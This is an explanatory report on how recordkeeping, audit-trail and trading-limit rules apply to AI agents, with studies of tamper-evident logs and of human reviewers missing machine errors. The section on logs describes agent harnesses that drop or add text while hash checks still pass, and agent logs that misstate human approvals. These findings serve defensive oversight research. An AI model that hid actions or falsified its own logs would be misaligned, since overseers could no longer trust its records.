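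WORM storage makes it hard to hide a bad trade by editing the ticket afterward. But a firm's working databases change all day, so many firms had to copy records into a separate archive that their staff had little other reason to use. In 2022 the SEC kept WORM as an option and added an audit-trail alternative, with a compliance date of May 3, 2023, according to the SEC staff's FAQ.

Suppose a broker enters a customer's order to sell at $41 or better, then corrects the price to $40. With WORM storage, the firm keeps both versions and cannot overwrite either. Under the audit-trail alternative, the working database may show only $40, but the system must also keep a complete history from which the firm can re-create the $41 ticket. eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* requires that history to include every modification and deletion, the date and time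 of each, any other information needed to show that the record is authentic, and, "if applicable," the identity of the individual who acted.

If an AI agent corrects the price, there may be no individual to name. The firm still has good reason to record which agent made the change, because it is required to keep whatever else is needed to show that the record is authentic. It must also prevent the agent from editing the history. WORM storage is safer here because even an agent with a manager's password cannot erase a stored file.

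Both options protect a record only after the firm has stored it. The system must automatically verify the completeness and accuracy of its storage process, but it can't store what the agent never recorded. By late 2024, the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties over business messages that employees had sent from personal phones and apps. The main problem was that the firms had never captured the messages, not that anyone had altered them.

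### Part 11: changes that leave the old entry visible

21 CFR Part 11 applies to electronic records that FDA rules require, including those of drug manufacturers. These manufacturers must use secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails to "independently record" when operators create, change or delete entries (eCFR). Changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2003).

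The requirement resembles good practice on paper, where a technician draws a single line through a wrong number so that it stays readable. For example, a technician might record a tank's temperature as 72°C at 9:14 and change it to 62°C at 9:31. With a limit of 65°C, the first entry would have triggered an investigation. The quality unit needs to see both numbers and when each was entered to judge whether the technician corrected a typing error or hid an overheated batch.

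The word "independently" matters most for AI agents. A technician cannot choose which of their actions the trail shows, because the computer writes it, but an agent that writes its own log could leave actions out unless separate software records what it does. The plant should also give the agent its own login. If the agent uses the technician's account, the trail will attribute the agent's changes to the technician.

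The FDA has said since 2003 that it will not enforce some of Part 11's requirements, including certain audit-trail provisions. IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025) notes that the FDA still enforces the underlying manufacturing rules. A plant that switched off its audit trails would therefore need another way to show that its batch records were complete and accurate.

### Whether prompts and reasoning are records

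Using an AI agent creates several kinds of text that older rules do not name. A *prompt* is the text the model receives, including the firm's standing instructions. The model may write out *intermediate reasoning* before it answers. A *tool call* is a request to other software, such as a database search.

Outputs are the easiest to classify because most rules classify a document by its function, regardless of who or what wrote it. *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms' use of GenAI* (Plyler, 2025) points out that a chatbot's answer to a customer may be correspondence or a retail communication that the firm must review and retain. An agent's order ticket or refusal letter is also a record. An unsent email that the agent drafted usually is not, because Rule 17a-4 covers communications the firm received or sent.

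Whether a broker must keep a prompt as a record depends on who wrote it. A customer's question to a broker's chatbot is a communication the firm received. An employee's question to an internal assistant is arguably among the "inter-office memoranda and communications" that Rule 17a-4 also covers. The counterargument is that a communication needs a human recipient, and that brokers do not archive every search an employee types into a database. The counterargument seems better for a simple lookup, but it is weaker when the employee tells an agent to email 40 customers about a fund, because the same instruction to a human assistant would be an interoffice message.

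Regulation B covers more of an agent's inputs. A lender must keep "written or recorded information used in evaluating the application", which would include bank data that an agent fetched and put into a prompt. Under the commentary, if a computer makes the decision using only the items that staff typed in from an application, the lender may keep those items and discard the rest of the form. This helps with a scorecard that has 12 inputs, but it is of little help with an agent that reads the entire form, because the agent has used all of it.

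Intermediate reasoning is the most contested kind of record. It can be the only text offered as an explanation of why the agent acted, so an examiner would want to read it. But no customer receives it, and it sometimes omits what drove the model's answer. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system that leaves out raw reasoning and records the action the model proposed instead. The paper gives three reasons: the form of the reasoning varies between models, logging it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a vendor's contract may forbid it.

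A reasonable test of whether text is a record is whether a person or system relied on it. If an agent summarizes an applicant's bank statements and a second agent decides from the summary, the summary is information used in evaluating the application, even if no person read it. The case for treating reasoning as a record is much weaker if no later step used it. No regulator has adopted this test. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that Rule 17a-4 does not settle whether a firm must keep prompts, retrieved documents or reasoning.

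Tool calls that change something usually leave a required record in another system, such as an order or a payment, but calls that only read data often leave none. HIPAA is the main exception. Its audit controls cover activity in systems that hold patient information, so a hospital must be able to see that an agent opened a chart, but it doesn't have to record what the agent concluded from the chart.

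Keeping everything would avoid these disputes, but it would add to the privacy risk and give opposing lawyers more evidence. Once a firm reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant material even if no sector rule classifies it as a record.

### When a vendor runs the model

Under Rule 17a-4, a broker that uses a vendor's model must still keep its own required records. If another company prepares or stores those records, that company must generally file a written undertaking with the SEC, acknowledging that the records belong to the broker and promising to hand them over on request. A cloud provider can file a less demanding undertaking, promising not to impede access, if the broker can regularly reach the records without the provider's help.

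These provisions suit a storage company better than an AI vendor. If a vendor deletes prompts after 30 days and the broker has no copies, the broker has broken the three-year rule for any prompts that were customer communications. It is also unclear whether a vendor that holds a prompt for a few seconds while answering it "maintains" a record. A broker can avoid both problems by saving each prompt and response in its own archive as they pass through its systems.

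Health care rules bind vendors more directly. A company that handles patient information for a hospital or health plan must have its own HIPAA audit controls. Medicare Advantage plans must require their contractors to give federal auditors access to relevant records, generally for 10 years after the contract ends.

Some vendors return only a summary of a model's reasoning or none at all, and a firm can't archive reasoning it doesn't receive, which is another reason to negotiate access before signing. Courts can also order a vendor to keep data it planned to delete, as a federal magistrate judge did in May 2025 when ordering OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs in *The New York Times*' copyright case.

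### A sample log entry

In this hypothetical log, a customer emails her broker, J. Ortiz, to ask him to sell 200 shares. An AI agent reads the email and prepares the order, but Ortiz has to approve it before it goes to the market.

| Field | Sample entry | Rule that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agent "desk-assistant", using its own login; responsible broker J. Ortiz | Rule 17a-3 for Ortiz; none for the agent |
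| Authority | Customer's instruction, no discretion; agent may prepare orders up to $25,000 but not send them | Rule 17a-3 requires a mark on discretionary orders; none for the agent's limits |
| Model version | Vendor's October 3, 2026 release; firm's instructions, version 14 | None |
| Inputs | Customer's email, received 2:01:40 p.m.; account shows 500 shares at 2:02:05 | Rule 17a-4 for the email; none for the account view the agent saw |
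| Tool calls | Looked up account 4417; fetched price; created draft ticket 88213 | None |
| Output | Ticket to sell 200 shares at the market price; draft reply to customer | Rule 17a-3 for the ticket; Rule 17a-4 for the reply once sent |
| Human approval | Ortiz opened the email, then approved "sell 200 shares, account 4417" at 2:05:10 | Rule 17a-3 requires the name of whoever entered the order; none for what Ortiz saw |
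| Final effect | 200 shares sold at $41.20 at 2:05:13; reply sent at 2:06:02 | Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 |

Rule 17a-3 is written for orders entered by a person. According to the text reproduced by the State of Nebraska, if a firm's order system can record only the responsible broker, the firm must be able to produce a separate record of any other person who entered or accepted the order. An AI agent is not a "person" in the ordinary sense, so the firm could arguably leave it out of both records.

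Rules in other sectors would fill some of these gaps. If the agent had been evaluating a loan, Regulation B would cover the account information it used. If it had opened a patient's chart, HIPAA would call for a record of the lookup. In a drug plant, Part 11 would require the approver's electronic signature to show a name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as "reviewed" or "approved". But none of the five rules in the first table expressly requires a record of the model version or a statement of the agent's limits. FINRA suggests tracking versions, and the OCC lists auditability as something its examiners may consider, but neither is binding.

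To fix a problem, a firm often needs fields that no rule requires. If the customer's email asked Ortiz to sell 20 shares, the required records would reveal the mistake, because the email and the ticket would not match. But those records would not show whether the agent misread the email or whether version 14 of the firm's instructions caused the error.

Researchers have not solved the problem either. Ren and colleagues surveyed studies of trading agents, looking for five elements: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from each order to its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. No study recorded more than three.

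### Why a log may not allow a rerun

An auditor who doubts the sample order might give the agent the same email to see whether it prepares the same ticket. The agent may prepare a different one even if the log is complete.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. An operator can often reduce this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but answers from a vendor's servers can still vary, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A busy server processes requests in batches of different sizes, which can change the order of its additions. When two words are almost equally likely, the tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that may change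 the rest of the answer. A model that runs alone on a firm's own computer, with a fixed random seed, can give exactly the same answer each time.

The vendor may also have updated or retired the model. The data may have changed too, since an agent that looks up the account today will find 300 shares instead of 500.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analyzed 2,957 runs of agents on invented financial tasks. In a task about faulty data records, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. For a trade with a negative price, it decided to quarantine the record in all three runs, but called a tool to alert a human only in the first. An auditor who compared only the decisions would have missed this difference. Newer models may be more consistent, but the number of runs also matters. If a model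 gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%, and eight runs with probability 43%. A firm that reports "the agent repeated its decision" should therefore state how many times it ran the agent.

None of the five rules in the first table generally requires a firm to rerun a decision. Two let a firm recreate certain documents instead of storing them, which is risky if a language model wrote them. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* allows a lender that uses a computerized system to discard its copy of a refusal letter if it can regenerate the pertinent information promptly. This works for a letter built from a template and a stored list of reasons. A language model asked to write the letter again may give different reasons, so the lender should keep the original.

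Rule 17a-4 makes more realistic allowances for software changes. A broker must keep its reports on unusual activity in customer accounts for 18 months or be able to produce them on request. If it has changed its computer system and can't reproduce a report in the original format, it may run the old data through the new system and attach an explanation of each change that affected the report. If it can't reproduce the report at all, it must provide the settings that generated it. A similar rule for AI agents would require the model version, instructions and inputs, since an identical rerun isn't always possible.

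Engineers can make a different kind of replay reliable by storing the model's answers. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that saves every response from the model and its tools. During a replay, the software returns the saved response when it recognizes the same request, instead of calling the model again. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) tested this approach on six recorded agent failures with simulated model responses. Full replays were identical across 20 repetitions. Chawla and Koul also replaced part of the software and ran it against the recorded failure, and these tests distinguished faulty code from repaired code in all six cases.

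This kind of replay shows what the agent's software did with the model's answers, but not why the model gave them or whether it would give them again. *NovaFabric* (2026) makes this distinction, treating a prompt rerun a month later as a new experiment.

Records also need to be organized. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 runs of a system that develops trading strategies, with a language model acting as the auditor. With files organized by stage of work and linked to each other, the model found all the evidence it was asked for and could replay every run. With the same files unorganized, it found 43% of the evidence and could replay none of the runs. A human examiner would probably do no better with a large folder of unlabeled files.

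### Logs that resist tampering

A common way to protect a log is a *hash chain*. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different fingerprint. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes the sample order from 200 shares to 20, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version, with a program that checks the chain and reports the first mismatch.

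Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. A hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits. It missed the edit to the final entry because no later entry depended on it. Sealing the entries in batches of 100 detected all ten. An operator could still keep two internally consistent logs and show each to a different auditor. The researchers detected this only when they also posted each batch's fingerprint to a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They accept that unalterable storage with a hash chain is enough for a company's internal audits. A broker that already uses WORM storage therefore has little reason to add a blockchain unless it expects disputes with other companies.

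Hash chains can also be compatible with privacy rules. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes and the outcome of each decision, so an auditor can still verify the chain. A regulated firm could use this method once a record's retention period has ended.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, though. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified a coding agent's *harness*, the software that runs the model and writes the log. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model hadn't written. The hash chain passed its check all 28 times. They also found that none of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record an outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it.

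Gaps in the records can be accidental. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left rejected replies out of its records in 19 of 28 unmodified runs. Careful reading doesn't reliably catch such problems. When Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records, one AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%.

A second record, kept outside the harness, worked far better. The researchers separately logged the traffic between the harness and the model, then compared the two records. On one set of runs, with rules fixed in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tests used coding tasks, and the method works only if the agent's operator can't alter the second log. But the principle should carry over to finance and medicine; auditors have long compared a company's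 books with its bank's statements.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies the same idea to human approval. In a constructed example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. An agent emails a document to a press address, and its log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window. But the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment, and the click alone doesn't show that the user approved this email. Zhao therefore recommends that an independent system record each approval and exactly what it covers.

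In the sample log, Ortiz's approval should come from the order system and include the account and the 200 shares. If the only record were "approved" in the agent's log, nobody could rule out that he had approved 20 shares. The firm already has outside evidence for other fields, because its mail server records the emails and the market confirms the sale. It probably has no independent record of the prompt the model received or the answer it gave. The firm could create one by routing the agent's traffic through a gateway that the agent can't control and sending a copy straight to the WORM archive.

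## Preset limits and stop controls on automated trading

A good log helps an examiner reconstruct a mistake, but a faulty trading program can ruin a firm before anyone reads the log. By 2010 trading programs could send more than 1,000 orders a second, far too many for a person to approve. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted Rule 15c3-5, calculates that a program repeating an order for 300 shares at $20 could send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

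The SEC was most concerned about brokers that let customers, such as hedge funds, send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier. The broker was legally responsible for these trades, but some brokers could not see or stop the orders. Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule, ended this "naked" access. It applies to any broker that can trade directly on an exchange or an *alternative trading system*, a private market for securities.

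### How the Market Access Rule works

Suppose a hedge fund uses an AI agent to trade through a broker. Before the agent sends its first order, the broker must set a credit limit for the fund, based on the fund's finances and trading history. If the limit is $10 million and the agent has already entered orders for $9.4 million, the broker's system must reject an order for another $1 million of stock before it reaches the market. A broker trading with its own money must set a similar limit on its own capital.

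The broker has to count orders when the agent enters them, because counting only completed trades could let the agent far exceed the limit. Some trading strategies cancel most of their orders, so the broker may count unfilled orders at less than their full value, using a model of how many will probably be filled. It must then keep checking that the model is accurate.

The broker must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier orders. A trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 might type 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a credit limit would not catch the error, but a check against the market price would.

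The system must also stop orders that would break a rule the broker can check in advance, such as orders for a stock in which trading has halted or a security the customer may not trade. Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use the system. The broker's surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately, but they can look for fraud later.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so only its staff may decide to change a limit. The broker may buy the software from an independent vendor, but it can't rely on software built by the hedge fund, because the fund would then be policing itself. The fund may add stricter limits. Under one exception, the broker may assign some of the legal checks by contract to another registered broker that knows the customer better, but the original broker remains responsible for them.

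The broker must review at least once a year whether the controls work. Its chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The SEC rejected some firms' requests to let a compliance officer or an outside firm certify instead. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for this certification. The broker must also keep a written description of the controls.

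The rule covers orders from both people and computers, according to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a set of nonbinding staff answers. A broker may use manual checks for an order that is phoned in, written on paper and traded by hand, but the checks must be automatic if any electronic system is involved. The existing rule therefore covers the hedge fund's AI agent, and the broker can limit how much the agent buys without understanding how it picks stocks.

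### Knight Capital on August 1, 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed stocks. One of its systems failed a year after the rule began to apply to the firm. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the consequences.

The system, a router called SMARS, split each customer order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the markets. Knight had written new code for it so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program starting on August 1. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it had moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function.

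Knight began installing the new code on July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. The emails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

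When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending child orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes.

Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen did not show the limit, and exceeding it did not stop the router. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short, and if these had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed the limit in less than a second.

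Knight's technology staff tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too. Knight lost more than $460 million.

| Stage | What went wrong | Control that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes, 2003–2005 | Knight left an unused function on live servers and disabled its counter | Deleting the function, or retesting it after the change |
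| Installation, from July 27 | A technician missed one server | A check by a second technician |
| Warnings, from 8:01 a.m. | Nobody acted on 97 emails | Sending error messages to staff who had to resolve them before the market opened |
| First faulty orders, 9:30 a.m. | The router kept filling orders that were already complete | Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and blocking the excess |
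| Growing positions | The $2 million limit blocked nothing | A firm-wide capital limit that automatically stopped new orders |
| Attempted repair | Staff spread the fault to more servers | Written instructions on when to disconnect the router |

The first three controls could have prevented the accident. The last three would have limited it even if Knight had never found the cause, so they are more useful against unforeseen faults.

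No one could have approved the orders one by one at that speed, and doing so might not have revealed the fault anyway, because a single child order could look normal. The error became obvious only when someone compared the total with what customers had ordered. Knight had checks for erroneous orders, but most of them ran before orders reached the router, which caused the problem. A firm that uses AI agents can make the same mistake by writing a spending limit into an agent's instructions. The limit is much safer in the payment system, which can block a transfer whatever the agent does.

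The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule in several ways. It lacked adequate checks for erroneous orders, an automatic capital limit, and procedures for installing code and responding to failures. Its written description of its controls was incomplete. Its reviews had mostly confirmed that existing controls worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also missed a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks accidentally traded on test data. It fixed only the system involved.

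The chief executive's certification was also defective. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. That is still a concern, because the certification is meant to make the chief executive pay attention.

The SEC announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying most of the findings. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the loss probably gave other brokers more reason to adopt limits and stop controls than the penalty did.

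### Limits that are too high or easy to bypass

Later cases mostly concern firms that had limits but set them badly. In January 2025 the SEC penalized Liquidnet, a broker that runs private trading venues. According to *In the Matter of Liquidnet, Inc* (2025), the firm had given customers a default limit of $1 billion in nearly every case examined, whatever their finances. Its system sent an alert when a customer reached 80% of the limit, but it could not block a new order that, added to earlier ones, would exceed the limit. A customer that had traded $900 million could therefore place another order for $125 million.

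Liquidnet had known about this gap since at least 2020. Its chief executive nevertheless certified compliance in 2020 and 2023, and did not certify it in 2021 or 2022. The available records indicate that no customer exceeded a limit, so a broker can break the rule without losing money. Reuters' *Liquidnet pays $5 million fine to settle US SEC charges* (2025) reports that the fine also covered failures to protect customers' trading information.

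Exchanges also enforce the rule. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* describes an $85,000 fine for faulty controls that lasted until April 2026. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, which does not name the firm but evidently covers the same case, reports that the firm blocked orders only above 500% of a stock's average daily volume and later cut that limit to 30%. For a stock that trades 100,000 shares a day, the change lowered the largest order allowed from 500,000 shares to 30,000.

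The firm's traders could also override some of the blocks, and until July 2025 the firm had no adequate system for recording and reviewing those overrides. People need some power to override, since an unusual order may be genuine. But if nobody reviews the overrides, a trader in a hurry can treat the limit as optional. According to FindKnowDo, the firm's predecessor had settled similar charges in 2023 and had wrongly said that it had fixed the problems or was fixing them. FX News Group, by contrast, reports no relevant disciplinary history.

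Choosing which quantity to limit can be as hard as choosing the limit itself. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock* describes a broker that sent an order to sell 140,000 shares priced at 13 cents. The order was worth about $18,000, which few dollar limits would catch, but it was nearly four times the stock's average daily volume. The price fell to $0.0002 in under a minute. The broker had a volume limit, but a coding error let the order bypass it. Nasdaq canceled 76 trades.

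The SEC lets each broker use its business judgment to set limits, because a sensible limit for a pension fund could bankrupt a small trading firm. But according to the SEC staff, a broker should be able to show why it chose a limit and how that limit meaningfully reduces its exposure. Celadon Financial Group could not produce any record of its reasons for choosing its limits, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq fines Celadon Financial Group for alleged rule violations*.

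### The CFTC's approach to futures

The Market Access Rule does not cover ordinary futures contracts, such as an agreement to buy oil in March at a fixed price. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates those markets. In 2015, it proposed controls at certain trading firms, the brokers that handle their orders, and the exchanges. It dropped the plan in *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020).

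The replacement, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles*, focuses on exchanges. They must have rules for traders that are meant to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading. They must also check all electronic orders before trading and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Exchanges had to comply by July 12, 2021, according to Mondaq's *Effective and Compliance Dates Set for CFTC Rule Amendments*. Commissioner Dan Berkovitz supported the rule in his *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* (2020) as "an incremental step" that applies directly to exchanges and only indirectly to traders.

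An exchange's checks protect its market even when a trader's broker is careless. But an exchange sees only the orders sent to it, so it can't tell whether a trader has taken on too much risk across several markets. Brokers are better placed to judge that, and a separate CFTC rule requires brokers that clear futures trades to set limits for each account and screen electronic orders automatically. The two kinds of checks work best together, since a fault in one may not affect the other.

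### Whether the model suits other AI agents

In both systems, people set limits in advance on how much a machine may do, and software enforces them without anyone approving each order. Under the Market Access Rule, a senior executive also certifies the controls. Preset limits are more reliable than a human on the loop who only watches a screen, as Knight's managers did. A firm still needs someone who can stop the machine, which is why FINRA suggests clear authority to shut down AI agents.

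Preset limits suit trading because orders move too fast for human approval, much of the possible harm can be measured in dollars and shares, and the broker often bears the loss if a limit is too loose. Agents that pay bills, make loans or decide insurance claims differ from trading programs in at least one of these ways.

#### Payments

Payments are the closest match to automated trading. A company that lets an AI agent pay its suppliers could cap each payment at $50,000 and the daily total at $400,000, reject a second payment for the same invoice, and allow transfers only to approved accounts. The daily cap should include pending payments, just as a broker counts orders before they become trades. Otherwise the agent could schedule $2 million of payments before the first one cleared.

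The main difficulty is that a payment may be impossible to recover. An exchange can cancel some clearly erroneous trades, but a fraudster who receives a wire transfer can empty the account within minutes. The company could hold any first payment to a new account for a day. Few suppliers would mind the wait, but the same delay would make most automated trading pointless. The company could also set stricter limits for payments that are harder to reverse, much as the OCC suggests that banks sort AI uses into risk tiers.

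#### Loans

A bank can cap how much an AI agent lends in a day, which limits the bank's losses from bad loans. The cap doesn't protect applicants the agent wrongly refuses, because a refusal adds nothing to the amount lent.

The bank could set a limit on refusals instead. Suppose the agent handles 400 similar applications a day and normally refuses 30% of them, or 120. If the applications are independent, the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 9, so more than 150 refusals would be very unusual. The bank could hold each day's refusals until the evening and investigate if the total passed 150. This would catch a sudden fault that made the agent misread everyone's income, but not an agent that wrongly refused five people every day, or one that refused the usual number but chose them unfairly.

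The limit should trigger an investigation and not work as a quota. If the agent had to approve everyone after the 150th refusal, it would lend to people who couldn't repay.

Speed is also a weaker reason to skip human approval in lending, because Regulation B's 30-day deadline leaves time for a person to review every refusal first. A lender that skips this review does so to save money or answer faster. Those can be good reasons, but they don't make human approval impossible, as it is when a trading system sends 1,000 orders a second.

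#### Insurance claims

Preset limits are least suited to denials of medical care. An insurer can cap the value of the claims an AI agent approves, but the dollar value of a denial is a poor measure of the harm. Refusing a $200 drug may put a patient in the hospital, while refusing a $20,000 bill for completed treatment may only lead to a payment dispute between the insurer and the hospital. If a patient goes without care and gets worse, paying the claim later will not reverse the harm.

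The insurer's incentives are also different. Knight was risking its own money, so it had good reason to want a limit that worked, and it still failed to build one. An insurer often saves money when its agent denies too much. If the insurer chose its own limit on denials, a certificate from its chief executive would give patients little protection. A regulator would probably have to set the limit, or at least require the insurer to publish it.

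Under the Market Access Rule, a broker's system must enforce numerical limits and also block an order until the broker has met any legal condition that applies before trading. The second requirement carries over well to the clinician's review that federal law requires of Medicare Advantage plans. A plan's mail system could block any denial based on medical necessity unless a separate system held a clinician's decision on that case. The agent could prepare the letter but could not send it before the clinician has decided, even by mistake.

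Such a block can confirm that a clinician signed, but not that the clinician read the file. The plan could also limit how fast each clinician signs, for example by holding any denials signed at a rate of more than 10 an hour. That would have stopped the 1.2-second sign-offs alleged against Cigna, though a clinician could still spend six minutes on each file without reading it carefully.

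## Evidence on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Giving clinicians more time for each sign-off helps patients only if they then notice when the software is wrong. Medicare's rule on denials, FINRA's supervision rules and the FDA's batch-release rule all depend partly on people noticing software errors. Studies, mostly of doctors, have found that reviewers often accept errors they would have avoided on their own.

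Automation bias is over-reliance on machines, and the FDA says urgency makes it worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to studies of aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A nurse makes an error of commission if she gives a drug the software recommends even though the patient's chart lists an allergy to it. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks the allergy because the software raised no alarm. Errors of omission are a particular danger when reviewers see only the cases an AI agent has flagged.

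### Experiments with doctors

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A rule that requires a qualified reviewer therefore reduces the number of machine errors that get through but doesn't eliminate them. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a real product that was wrong 30% of the time.

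Reviewers trained to evaluate AI output critically can still miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

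In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The assistant was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions in the paper. The doctors had answered 48 of those 92 correctly on their own, but only 31, about a third, after seeing the assistant's answer. Across all the decisions, they did better with the assistant than without it, but worse than the assistant alone, which was right 87.5% of the time.

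When the doctors thought a cited source supported a wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no source supported it. The numbers are small, and the questions with convincing but misleading sources may have been harder. Still, firms that expect links to source documents to make review reliable have reason for caution, because a reviewer who sees a plausible source may not read it closely.

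Deferring to a machine does little harm if the machine is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized trial of software that reads lung tissue, in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). After seeing the AI's output, pathologists became less accurate in only 0.6% of observations and more accurate in a larger share.

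### Debt judgments and loans

Some office work suits human checking better because the reviewer can compare the machine's answer with a document. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which a company that buys unpaid debts asks a court to rule in its favor because the debtor never responded. Sixty-six law students checked whether each case met seven requirements, such as proof that the company owned the debt. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the relevant page.

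The assisted students were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted a few that unassisted students avoided. They were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but those differences could be due to chance.

The students had a checklist and up to 10 minutes per case, while staff at the Los Angeles court that supplied the cases spend four minutes on average. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, the researchers found six with defects that should have prevented judgment, but the court had granted all 92. A fair evaluation would therefore compare an AI system with an organization's actual reviewers, who may already be missing many errors.

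In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job. Some got advice from an AI that favored men and Germans, and others from one that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told each participant which kind of AI it was, yet the professionals followed the discriminatory AI just as readily as the fair one. They slightly favored women when choosing without AI but favored men when advised by the discriminatory AI.

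However, even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice *algorithm aversion*. The 2023 experiment used small sums in a game as "loans", so it doesn't measure how real lenders behave. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded from it that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The experiment also suggests that a regulator shouldn't treat frequent overrides as proof of careful review, because a reviewer can reject much of a machine's advice and still leave its bias in place.

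### What Medicare appeals can and cannot show

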